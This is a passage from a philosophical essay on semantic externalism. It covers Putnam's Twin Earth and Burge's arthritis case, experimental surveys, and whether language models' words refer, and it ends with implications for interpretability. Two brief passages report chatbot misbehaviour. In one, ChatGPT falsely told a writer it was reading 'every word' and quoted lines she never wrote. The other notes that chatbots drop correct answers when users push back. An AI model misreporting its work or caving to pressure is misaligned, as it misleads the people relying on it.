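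They also trained their participants first, because some people in early trials had counted a statement as true if the speaker believed it. The training explained that a speaker can believe a statement that is false, using a story about a shopper who says that the tomatoes are on special offer, not knowing that the offer has just ended. About a quarter of participants never passed the training and didn't go on to the study. A critic could say that the story encouraged the rest to think of Mary as another honest person who has got her facts wrong. But without some such training, we can't easily tell whether people who call Mary's statement true are disagreeing with Putnam or only excusing her.

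Both groups of participants had the training, so it can't explain the difference between the settlers and the sleepers. When the settlers had used "water" every day, 32% of participants changed their answer from false to true, compared with 2% when the settlers had slept. For "salt", the figures were 47% and 9%. Externalists usually assume that in slow-switching cases Oscar's word eventually comes to apply to XYZ. Many participants agreed, but after forty years 60% still thought that what Mary said about water was false.

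Koch and Wiegmann take this as evidence against Kripke's view that a word keeps its reference as long as speakers intend to preserve it. They prefer Gareth Evans's view that a name refers to the main source of the information speakers associate with it. Evans's example was "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island, apparently without anyone intending the change. He expected a long period of confusion during such changes, when the name has no definite reference. That would explain why participants were divided about Mary, but it also makes his view hard to refute with a survey.

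### The catoblepas

Michael Devitt, who has long defended a causal theory of reference, suspected that the mixed results came from asking people the wrong questions. He argues that speaking a language doesn't make someone an authority on what its words refer to, any more than riding a bicycle makes someone an authority on balance. So he and Porter studied how people use a word when they write.

In one study, 80 people read about the catoblepas, an animal that medieval scholars described as a kind of bull with a very heavy head, a scaly back and poisonous breath. In the story, historians discover that these scholars had seen wildebeest and misunderstood what they saw. If "catoblepas" applies to whatever fits the description, catoblepas never existed, but if it applies to the animals that the word's use traces back to, they are wildebeest.

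Participants wrote down what textbooks should say about the catoblepas. Thirty wrote about it as a real animal that people had misdescribed, 23 wrote that it never existed, and 27 gave answers that Devitt and Porter couldn't classify. They had hoped for a different result, so they tried simpler questions. In one new group, 89% agreed that catoblepas were real animals that people had described falsely, while in another, 82.5% agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. When 62 more people judged both statements, half contradicted themselves.

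Some of these contradictions may be only apparent. Someone who says that the Loch Ness monster turned out to be a floating log doesn't think there is a monster made of wood. One participant similarly wrote that the animals were really wildebeest, so there was no such thing as a catoblepas.

Devitt and Porter concluded that no single theory fits all natural-kind words, because some work by description, some by causal history, and some by a mixture. They also concluded that experiments like theirs are poor tests, because the participants have only just met the word or have to imagine something fantastic. The second conclusion is more convincing, and it weakens the support for the first. It also applies to an experiment that Genone and Lombrozo ran in 2012 with an invented disease, "tyleritis". They asked participants whether two speakers were using the word for the same disease, and found that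 most relied on both causes and descriptions. Unlike Burge's patient, who grew up among people who talk about arthritis, these participants had not grown up hearing the word.

### First answers and second thoughts

Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, object that most of these experiments record only people's first reactions. When one of them heard the Twin Earth story as a student, he first answered that XYZ is water. He soon took it back and clearly felt he had made a mistake. A survey taken before he changed his mind would have recorded him as disagreeing with Putnam. They think that what a person's word refers to depends on how that person would correct their own use of it after learning more.

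Cohnitz and Haukioja illustrate the idea by comparing "bachelor" with "gold". Suppose scientists found a certain brain structure in nearly all bachelors and in a few married women. Nobody would start calling those women bachelors. But suppose nearly all the metal we call gold had one atomic number, a few pieces had another, and some greenish metal had the same atomic number as most gold. They think we would then stop calling the odd pieces gold and start counting the greenish metal as gold. If they are right, the two words really do differ, whatever people say at first about Twin Earth.

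Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja tried to measure such corrections in a 2009 study. They told people about newly found samples that looked like a known kind and either shared its underlying nature or didn't, and asked whether the samples belonged to the kind. Then they said that scientists had been mistaken about the underlying nature, and asked again. Most participants changed their answers to match the new information. The researchers took this as support for externalism, but Cohnitz and Haukioja call the results inconclusive because some people still answered as an internalist would.

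The experiment used invented kinds because a trial run with water had failed. When told that scientists had found XYZ in the lakes and rivers, many participants concluded that the scientists had lost their minds. Experimenters who use a familiar word therefore risk people refusing to believe the story, but people may not have settled on a use for a new word.

There is also a problem with counting corrections. The student may have changed his mind because an older student had commented on his answer, and he may only have learned what philosophers expect people to say. Cohnitz and Haukioja recognize that a speaker can change how she uses a word either because she thinks she was mistaken or because she wants to fit in. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking whether her earlier statements were false, since she will say they were only if she thinks she was mistaken.

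Devitt's distrust of people's opinions about reference is reasonable when the question is whether two speakers are referring to the same disease, but less reasonable when it is whether something is water. Jylkkä points out that judging heated, gaseous gold to be gold is an act of classification, like calling a ring gold. If such judgements were no evidence of what "gold" refers to, Kripke and Putnam couldn't have used them against descriptivism.

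The externalist's most natural reply to the surveys is that people's judgements about cases are only evidence for a theory of reference, which is an account of what makes a word apply to something. If half the population called whales fish, whales would still be mammals. This is a good reply when people lack information, but Tobia and colleagues told their participants what the liquid was like and what it wasn't made of. If well-informed people still disagree after thinking it over, an externalist who says that some of them are wrong about "water" has to explain what makes them wrong.

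One possible explanation is David Lewis's view that some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the more natural candidates whatever speakers intend. Cohnitz and Haukioja object that reference would then no longer explain how people use language. Suppose a community uses a word for anything that serves a certain purpose, and its members always correct one another accordingly. If some outside fact made the word refer to a natural kind instead, its reference wouldn't help explain how these people understand each other or carry out a plan together. The objection is strong when nobody's use of a word reflects its supposed reference, but weaker when speakers disagree, because the naturalness of one candidate might then settle what their use leaves undecided.

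Putnam needs only one counterexample to refute the two descriptivist assumptions. If "water" has even one sense in which composition determines what counts as water, he can construct a counterexample by having both Oscars use the word in that sense. The surveys cast doubt on the claim that people use the word only in that sense. Their respondents were also modern speakers who grew up hearing that water is H2O, whereas Putnam's story is set in 1750.

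### What chemists count as the same liquid

Even if people care about a liquid's hidden nature, there must be some way for that nature to determine whether the liquid is water. Putnam relied on science to establish which samples are the same liquid, but several philosophers of chemistry have argued that science doesn't give a single answer.

Isotopes are one difficulty. In heavy water, the hydrogen atoms are deuterium, which has an extra neutron. Heavy water is about 11% denser than ordinary water, freezes at nearly 4 °C and is poisonous in large amounts. Chemists count it as a form of water, and ordinary water contains a little deuterium. But Joseph LaPorte argued that the way people used "water" before the discovery of isotopes did not require this decision. Chemists could have said, equally correctly, that they had found a different liquid very like water.

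Even in pure liquid water, H2O molecules constantly form and break weak bonds with their neighbours, and a few split into charged parts. A single molecule can't freeze or boil. Paul Needham therefore doubted that being water is simply a matter of containing one kind of molecule. He thought chemists can tell substances apart by their large-scale behaviour, for example by whether entropy increases when two samples at the same temperature and pressure mix. Heavy water and ordinary water are different substances by that test.

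Lake water contains salts, gases and living things, and no chemical law sets a limit on how much of these it can contain before it stops being water. Michael Weisberg argued that chemists sort samples differently for different purposes, so ordinary speakers have no single chemical standard to defer to.

These are good objections to the slogan that water is H2O, but weaker objections to Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth. Chemists' standards differ on heavy water, but all of them would presumably separate H2O from XYZ. Robin Hendry has suggested a better version of the slogan, that water is the substance that forms when H2O molecules come together and interact, which allows for the bonds and the charged parts. Cohnitz and Haukioja add that externalism doesn't require one hidden essence. A bundle of properties, or a list of alternatives, could determine what "water" applies to, as long as speakers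 can use the word without knowing what these are.

Chemistry can't show, however, whether people in 1750 cared what a liquid was made of, so it doesn't remove McDowell's doubt about Putnam's grounds for his verdict.

None of this affects Burge's patient, because "arthritis" doesn't depend on a single hidden nature. If chemists gave up the idea of sameness of liquid, the patient would still be wrong to think he has arthritis in his thigh. The experiments on XYZ, gold and tigers also have little bearing on Burge's argument, because they vary what a thing is made of, not how other people use the word. His argument depends on whether people treat others' use as a standard for their own.

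### Whom people ask

In a 1990 study, Malt described things that seemed halfway between two kinds, such as a tree between an oak and a maple. People could say that they would ask an expert which it was, or that it could be called by either name. They usually chose to ask an expert about natural kinds, and more often accepted either name for man-made things.

This supports Putnam's idea that people rely on experts about trees. It need not count against Burge's view that his argument also works for sofas, because his examples aren't borderline cases. A person can think it doesn't matter whether we call an odd piece of furniture a sofa or an armchair, and still accept correction if she calls a table a sofa.

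The study also doesn't show what people want from the expert. De Brabanter and Leclercq distinguish three ways of deferring. A speaker may accept the definition that experts have agreed on, as the patient does. She may follow common usage, as with "game", which has no expert definition. Or she may defer to the nature of the thing itself, and trust experts only because they know most about it. Malt's participants were probably deferring in the third way when they asked about a tree, which is the kind of deference Putnam's "gold" requires.

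In experiments reported in 2001, Braisby tested whether expert opinion changes what people call things. Even large genetic changes to a plant or animal had only a modest effect on whether people still counted it as the same kind. People followed experts' classifications only under some conditions, and they also followed those of people with no special knowledge. These results fit poorly with the idea that experts alone decide what natural-kind words apply to. Burge can accept them more easily, because the practice that the patient in his example misunderstands doesn't belong only to doctors.

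People also tend to overlook how much they rely on others. Kominsky and Keil (2014) asked adults and children how many differences they could name between the meanings of two similar words, and then asked them to list the differences. Both groups overestimated what they knew, young children most of all, though the adults did know that other people could tell them more. This overestimation fits Burge's patient, who has used "arthritis" for years without suspecting that he misunderstands it. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that he thinks of the disease as whatever doctors call "arthritis", since a person who believes he already knows what a word means has little reason to think of the disease in terms of other people's usage.

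In 2002, Donna Lutz and Keil found that three-year-olds could often say whether a doctor or a car mechanic would know more about a familiar subject, and that four- and five-year-olds could do the same for less obvious questions. A child who knows almost nothing about hearts can therefore know to ask a doctor. But she might ask only to learn more about hearts, so this doesn't show that her word "heart" already has whatever meaning the doctor gives it.

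To test Burge's claim, an experimenter would have to let people use a familiar word wrongly, tell them how others use it, and then ask about their earlier statements. Cohnitz and Haukioja propose a similar test for natural-kind words, which involves telling participants that all the relevant experts would classify a sample differently and seeing whether they revise their answers. They treat the result as an open question. A participant who says "I was wrong" has accepted the experts' use as the standard for her earlier statement, as Burge's patient does, but one who says "I didn't know you used it that way" may have had a concept of her own, as Crane and Segal would expect.

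## Do a language model's words refer to anything?

A language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a piece and adding it to the text. Burge's patient learned the word "arthritis" from other people and used it without fully understanding it, and a model learns nearly all its words from people. If the patient's word refers to arthritis because of how other people use it, perhaps the model's word does too.

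### Form without reference

A model that has learned only from text has never seen or tasted an apple, and it couldn't sort apples from oranges. It has met the word "apple" only in the company of other words. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, retells a story that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use to show why this matters. A brilliant octopus eavesdrops on people on land until it can use "coconut" exactly as they do. Because it has never been on land, it can't connect the word with coconuts, and Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what "coconut" means. A similar argument about reference is short:

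1. A language model receives only form, that is, symbols and the order they come in.
2. Form doesn't determine reference, since the same symbols could stand for anything.
3. So a language model's words don't refer to anything.

Many current models also process images, run code and browse the web, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains, but these abilities don't settle the argument. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, argues that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient to give a model's symbols reference. Models also write a great deal about people who died long ago, and a camera can't put a model in contact with those people now.

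### Ants, a student and a model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answered the skeptic by comparing three producers of the same sentence. In one case, ants happen to crawl into a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything, though a passer-by could read the pattern as a sentence.

Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. He had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made this claim. The claim is false, because Gödel proved the theorem. Since Luke has said something false about Peano, his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Yet his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. He may assume that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but Mandelkern and Linzen point out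 that even this could be wrong, since both men might have gone by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and got their present names later.

Knowledge of Peano therefore can't be what distinguishes Luke from the ants. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke differs from them because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano through the kind of chain Kripke described.

Suppose someone trains a language model on the article Luke read, and the model produces the same false sentence. People had already used the article's words to refer to things, and because of this history the model received more than form, contrary to what the skeptic said. Luke doesn't know the history of "Peano" and is mistaken about whom it leads to, yet that history still fixes what his word refers to. So the model's ignorance of the history doesn't prevent its word from referring either.

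Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words may refer and that the argument from form doesn't show otherwise. On their account, whether the words do refer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. Models converse much as people do, which is some evidence that they belong, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't regard it as decisive. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. A word can refer to Peano even if whatever produced it wasn't talking about him, just as a word can refer to one person when the speaker has another in mind.

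Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages he composes with his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would presumably accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching things. But Izzy is a person, and one of his messages is "Get me out of here!" A skeptic can therefore agree that his words refer, but say they do so because of what he means by them.

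Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a word's history generally determines its reference. If he is right, the comparison with Luke doesn't support the conclusion about models, although models' words might still refer for some other reason.

### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

Kripke held that anyone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. A man who names his aardvark "Napoleon" has no such intention, so he doesn't refer to the emperor. If Kripke was right, a model whose training text mentions Peano can borrow his name only if it intends to use it as others do.

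Mandelkern and Linzen consider three versions of the requirement. In the first, a speaker must intend the name to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, but Luke's case refutes this. In the second, she must think explicitly about how her community uses the name, but small children refer to people without doing so. The third and most plausible version requires only an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which a child could have. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have one too. A critic might say that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own, but the two warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

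Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models fail even the undemanding version. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, in which case her intention decides what "bat" means here. They extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could have meant something else under other conventions, so a speaker has to latch on to one set. "There is something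 in the boot" may be about a car in British English and is about footwear in Canadian English.

The intention can be entirely implicit. In their version of Luke's story, Lucy reads about Peano on an unreliable website. Reading the page gives her a concept of Peano, which explains what she later says using the name. If she also called her aardvark "Peano", a second concept would be needed to explain her remarks about the aardvark.

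Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing comparable. Software first cuts the text into pieces, which often aren't meaningful units, and gives each piece a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the equipment. They doubt that a network can register that its numbers stand for words, since the same kind of network can learn from brain scans or proteins instead of text. Training adjusts the network only to predict text, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict. They explain the appearance of meaning as a useful pretence. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model mentions bats, the reader treats the answer as if a competent speaker had written it, and so thinks of the animal.

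The example of Sita convincingly shows that intention can settle which of two established meanings a word has. But if nobody intends either one, the word might remain ambiguous rather than have no meaning. The claim about "bat" also describes only the start of the process. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that a model then adjusts its representation of each word to fit the surrounding text. "Racket" gets a different representation next to "tennis" than next to "din". This helps with ambiguity, but it doesn't show that the model intends anything.

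### Koch's defence

Koch assumes, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, that models have no intentions, but unlike them he concludes that a model's words can refer. A model can't point at a baby and name her, but it doesn't need to do that to use her name to refer to her. The people who wrote its training text were already links in chains of use that lead back to Peano or Barack Obama, so the question is what it takes for the model to become another link.

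Koch finds Kripke's requirement unclear in two ways. A speaker might have to intend to use a name as other people do, or she might only have to avoid intending to use it differently. The requirement might also apply only when she first picks up the name, or every time she uses it. Koch concludes that reference doesn't depend on intentions that models are unable to form.

If the requirement only rules out conflicting intentions, anything without intentions satisfies it. A model has no conflicting intention, so it passes, unlike the man with the aardvark. The ants still fail, because they never got the name from anyone. But a parrot also passes, since it learned "I have arthritis" from people and has no plan to use "arthritis" for anything else. A defender of this reading must therefore accept that the parrot's word refers to arthritis or find something that models have and parrots lack. The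 first option isn't absurd, since it doesn't imply that the parrot has told anyone about its health. For the second, a defender could point out that a model, unlike the parrot, uses a word in new sentences and connects it with related words.

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and offers an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do with words. Koch has since defended the Kripkean approach against Green. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the human chain reaches the model but still holds that the model's output can be true or false. The phrase "design intention" in its subtitle suggests that a model's builders can supply what the model lacks.

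### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have intentions to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false of people too. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead of "cats". She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message he wrote for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then tests a patient, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

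In their view, which word a person has produced depends on which item in her mental vocabulary it came from and on where that item came from. A model also selects among items acquired from earlier uses. They compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. They think the aardvark's name is a new word that happens to be spelled like an old one, so the case doesn't show that an old word needs an intention to keep its reference.

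The slips show that a word can have a meaning its speaker didn't intend on that occasion. But the contestant did intend to speak English and to say something about animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could require only general intentions like these, which they think models lack. So the slips refute the requirement that each word have its own intention, but not every requirement that a speaker have intentions.

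Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots must assume that the output is meaningful. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Calling this false assumes that the words had a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the statement is false as people naturally read it. That seems a weak complaint about a machine that has misinformed someone, because it makes the error depend on what the reader pretends.

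### An internalist rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, share this concern about errors but reject Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion. They first object that externalist theories suit little besides names and natural-kind words. The word "democracy" doesn't trace back to an object that somebody once named. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is.

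They are right about "here". Their point about "democracy" is weaker, because the word might work like Burge's "contract", and a model that learned it from people might inherit the standard set by those people's use of it.

Their deeper objection, which they trace to P. F. Strawson, is that people, not words, refer to things. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader exactly the same letters. The difference, they say, lies in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something and interprets his message accordingly. They also imagine training a model only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow, even if the model became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia.

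Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that this model's words wouldn't refer, because ant trails, unlike the sentences in Wikipedia, have no history that leads back to Peano. An externalist should expect that two models could be exactly alike inside and still differ in whether their words refer, much as Oscar1 and Oscar2 are alike inside but differ in what their word "water" refers to.

Baggio and Murphy suggest that output can be *about* a subject without referring to it. On their view, a model's summary of some physics papers is about electrons, because it has the same subject as it would if a person had written it, and readers can judge its accuracy. Their position is fairly close to that of their opponents, Mandelkern and Linzen, who also set aside whether the model refers and also want "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" to be a false statement about Peano.

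### Dropping the human-centred parts

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think the trouble lies in how philosophers have stated externalist theories. They describe Lucie, who applies for a mortgage and gets a credit score of 550 from an AI system called SmartCredit. She wants to know what makes this number a judgement about her creditworthiness. Part of the answer is that the programmers trained the system by comparing its outputs with scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program might have ended up identifying people's political affiliation.

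This makes an externalist account natural, since the system's history helps determine what its output means. But existing accounts describe that history in terms of what people do, such as naming a baby or intending to follow other speakers. Cappelen and Dever propose keeping the causal connection and dropping the human-centred details. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the resulting principle for names is roughly that a system can denote whatever is the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. Cappelen and Dever also suggest choosing between theories of this kind by preferring interpretations that give the interpreter the most knowledge.

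Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a name refers to its main source in the training text, a model's "Muhammad" might refer to a famous boxer even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could avoid this by also counting the current conversation as a source. A more serious objection is that most effects don't represent their causes, so reference must require more than a causal source.

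Calling a condition human-centred also isn't enough to justify dropping it. Kripke's condition explained why the aardvark's name doesn't refer to the emperor, and a theory without it needs another explanation, which Stone and Stojnić try to give.

In a later book, Cappelen and Dever defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. They therefore reject the third of the three claims, that chatbots have no intentions to communicate. Stone and Stojnić complain that the book doesn't explain what such intentions would be in a system like ChatGPT.

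### Names that a model invents

All accounts that rely on inheritance face a problem when a model makes up a name. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reach this problem by considering the view that models, like libraries and photocopiers, only pass on what people have written. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody intended to make the copy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful, so they don't require the machine that makes the marks to have intentions, as long as it preserves an author's meaning.

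Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences can borrow their meaning in this way. A program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names might turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. A language model does something more complicated, but it still uses intelligible text to produce new intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

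Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns. If English words had different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, training would produce the same model. That is probably true, but it isn't a good reason to deny that a model's words refer. Putnam's two Oscars also say the same things in the same circumstances, and he concluded that their words refer to different liquids.

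Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state true facts without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model can't have inherited the reference from its training text. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names the parts. They assumed that models could do this and didn't test how reliably.

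One could still look for a human intention somewhere, and they consider four places:

- **The people who rate a model's answers during training.** But a model without this training could probably invent names just as well.
- **The designers.** But if one team built a model to chat and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first model's words referred.
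- **The person who writes the request.** But a program could produce the same request by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but a reader can also make sense of marks that the wind has left in sand.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest, as a simpler explanation, that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that this theory is correct, but they conclude that anyone who takes it seriously should count invented names as some evidence that models have intentions.

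Stone and Stojnić deny that an intention is necessary even here. Suppose a friend plays the same game and writes the same description, but mistakenly has in mind Paul Barras, who survived the Revolution. They judge that his text is still about Robespierre, because the words around an invented name can fix what the name refers to. Kripke allowed something similar when he said that Le Verrier could have introduced "Neptune" by description. On this view, the model would need only the inherited meanings of phrases like "Committee of Public Safety" for its invented name to refer.

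But the description may not be enough to single out Robespierre, because Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also belonged to the committee and died on the same day. The remark about paranoia suggests Robespierre but hardly settles the matter. If the model, when questioned further, consistently answered that Starlight came from Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, and gave other details that fit only him, that would be evidence that something in the model had singled him out before the text did. If some answers fit Robespierre and others fit Saint-Just, the case for an intention would be much weaker.

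### Following a standard or repeating it

Experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because Stone and Stojnić think a model's words refer regardless of what the model intends. But experiments could bear on the question Mandelkern and Linzen left open, whether a model implicitly intends to use words as its community does.

Burge's patient gave a sign of such an intention when he accepted that his claim about his thigh was false. A model gives no such sign when it writes that arthritis occurs only in joints, because it can repeat that sentence from medical texts without treating it as a standard for anything else it writes. A model's apology when someone corrects it also proves little. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, and a model that gives way to everybody isn't deferring to experts.

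A better test would start with a mistake. Researchers could train a model on text in which ordinary speakers apply a medical word too widely, and leave out the experts' use. When the model had come to use the word as those speakers do, the researchers could compare its reactions to three people:

- a specialist who explains how doctors use the word;
- a confident user with no special knowledge who gives a wrong definition;
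- a user who proposes giving the word a new meaning for the rest of the conversation.

If the model treated expert use as its standard, it should admit to the specialist that its own earlier statement was false, and it should reject the confident user's definition. It should accept the third person's proposal without calling its earlier statements mistaken. If it just repeated whatever it had last read, it would probably adopt all three definitions in the same way. The researchers could also check whether it corrected conclusions that nobody had mentioned, such as an earlier count of a clinic's patients with the disease.

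Even if a model passed by imitating the many people in its training text who accept correction from doctors but not from strangers, its deference could still be real, since children also learn whom to trust partly by watching others. Failing the test wouldn't prove that the model's words don't refer to anything, since a patient who argues with his doctor about arthritis is still talking about arthritis.

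Good answers would not be enough for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. On their account, Lucy implicitly defers because her concept of Peano explains what she says when she uses his name. Conversation alone may not reveal whether anything inside a model explains what it says in the same way.

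## What the argument implies for reading concepts inside a neural network

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and transforms the list, layer by layer, before it predicts the next piece. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how each layer transforms the list. Anyone who has the weights can record every step, which makes a model far easier to examine than a human brain. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a network does from these inner workings, and many of its researchers want to know which concepts a network uses. If Putnam and Burge are right about people, even a complete record of a network's inner workings may not be enough to identify those concepts.

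### Finding a "water" feature

Networks seldom represent a concept with a single unit, so researchers look for patterns across many units. If we picture the units' activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a pattern is a direction in that space. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the main methods for finding such patterns.

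A probe is a simple classifier. To build one for water, researchers record a network's activity while it processes passages about water and passages about other things, then train the classifier to tell the two apart. Probes work only for topics researchers have thought of in advance, a limitation that sparse autoencoders don't have. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to reproduce the first one's activity through a very wide middle layer in which only a few units can be active at once. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to their model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge constantly.

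*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a state that merely carries information from one that the rest of the system uses. A successful probe shows only that a pattern of activity carries information about water. If amplifying that pattern changes the network's output, this shows that the network uses it.

Neither result settles what the pattern represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside a network and for the thing in the world it supposedly stands for. Here it means the pattern. A "water" feature might stand for H2O, for any clear drinkable liquid, or only for the word "water" and its synonyms, since all three go together in ordinary text.

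In an example from Landau and Keren (2026), *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a horse in poor light sets off the state that dogs usually set off. We could say that the state represents dogs and misrepresented the horse, or that it represents anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse and was correct. Jerry Fodor called a version of this problem the disjunction problem. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to some other bridges, and correlations alone can't tell us whether those responses were errors. Burge and his internalist critics disagree in much the same way about the patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. If a model's "arthritis" feature responded to a story about a sore thigh, Burge's followers could call it an arthritis feature that had misfired, and Crane could call it a "tharthritis" feature that was working properly.

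### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a network on everything their people had written by 1750, when nobody could tell H2O from XYZ. If the two collections of text match letter for letter, and the engineers start from the same random numbers and use the text in the same order, both networks end up with the same weights, because training is arithmetic. The networks are closer duplicates than Putnam's two Oscars, whose bodies contain different liquids.

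Each network has a feature that responds to passages about rain, wells and thirst. A probe that finds it in one network will find it in the other, and amplifying it will make both write about rivers in exactly the same words. But H2O led people on Earth to write the passages that one network was trained on, while XYZ led people on Twin Earth to write the other's. If that history determines what the networks' words refer to, as Mandelkern and Linzen's argument suggests, then "water" refers to different liquids in the two networks' output. Extending this conclusion to the features requires a further premise, that an internal state gets its content from the things people used the corresponding words for. An externalist will find this premise natural, but someone could accept the conclusion about words and deny that anything inside the network represents either liquid.

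The team on Earth would label the feature "water", meaning H2O, and the team on Twin Earth would use the same label to mean XYZ. If the externalist is right, both labels are correct, because each team learned the word from the community that supplied the text. But if the Earth team received the Twin Earth network and labelled its feature "water", the label would be wrong. The researchers could not discover the mistake by measuring the weights and would have to find out where the text came from.

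### An arthritis case for a model

Burge's arthritis example is harder to build for a language model than Putnam's Twin Earth example. Twin Earth works because the difference between the liquids does not appear in the text. The arthritis example depends on a difference in how people use a word, and language models learn from how people use words.

The patient could be the same in both communities because he had come across so little of what people say about arthritis. But a model's training text includes medical books, dictionaries and patients' letters, which in one community state that arthritis occurs only in joints and in the other describe arthritis of the thigh. Different text produces different weights, so the two models wouldn't be duplicates, and an internalist could attribute any difference in content to their weights. Burge's version of Twin Earth, in which chemists already know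 the formulas, would fail for models for the same reason.

To get two identical networks, the engineers would have to leave out more than the experts' writing. Where doctors diagnose arthritis in thighs, patients will complain about their arthritic thighs, and over millions of documents even small differences of this kind would affect the weights. The engineers would have to keep only passages that people had written in both communities, such as complaints about stiff fingers in cold weather. Each network might then continue a story about a man with a sore leg by writing that his arthritis had spread to his thigh. By Burge's reasoning, the first network's sentence applies "arthritis" wrongly and the second's applies it correctly, because the people who wrote the passages relied on different doctors.

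This is less convincing than the original. The patient lives among doctors and accepts their corrections, while the filtered network has only the passages. A follower of Burge can answer that accepting correction is a sign that someone shares a standard, not what makes the standard apply. But without that sign, there is less reason to think that any doctors' standard applies to the network.

A word with an unwritten standard makes a cleaner example than most medical terms, because doctors write their standards down. Suppose butchers in two towns differ on whether "brisket" applies to lamb, but the difference shows only in what they say and sell at the counter, and everything written about brisket is the same in both towns. Networks trained on the two towns' writing could be identical even though the word applies to different cuts in each town.

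A model that has processed the full written record is more like the well-read layman than like Burge's patient. Other people's use of "arthritis" still shapes what the model does with the word, but only by changing its weights. Most models therefore can't provide the kind of example Burge used to support his view of people, in which the community varies and the individual stays the same, though this doesn't count against the view itself.

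### A log of a system's thoughts

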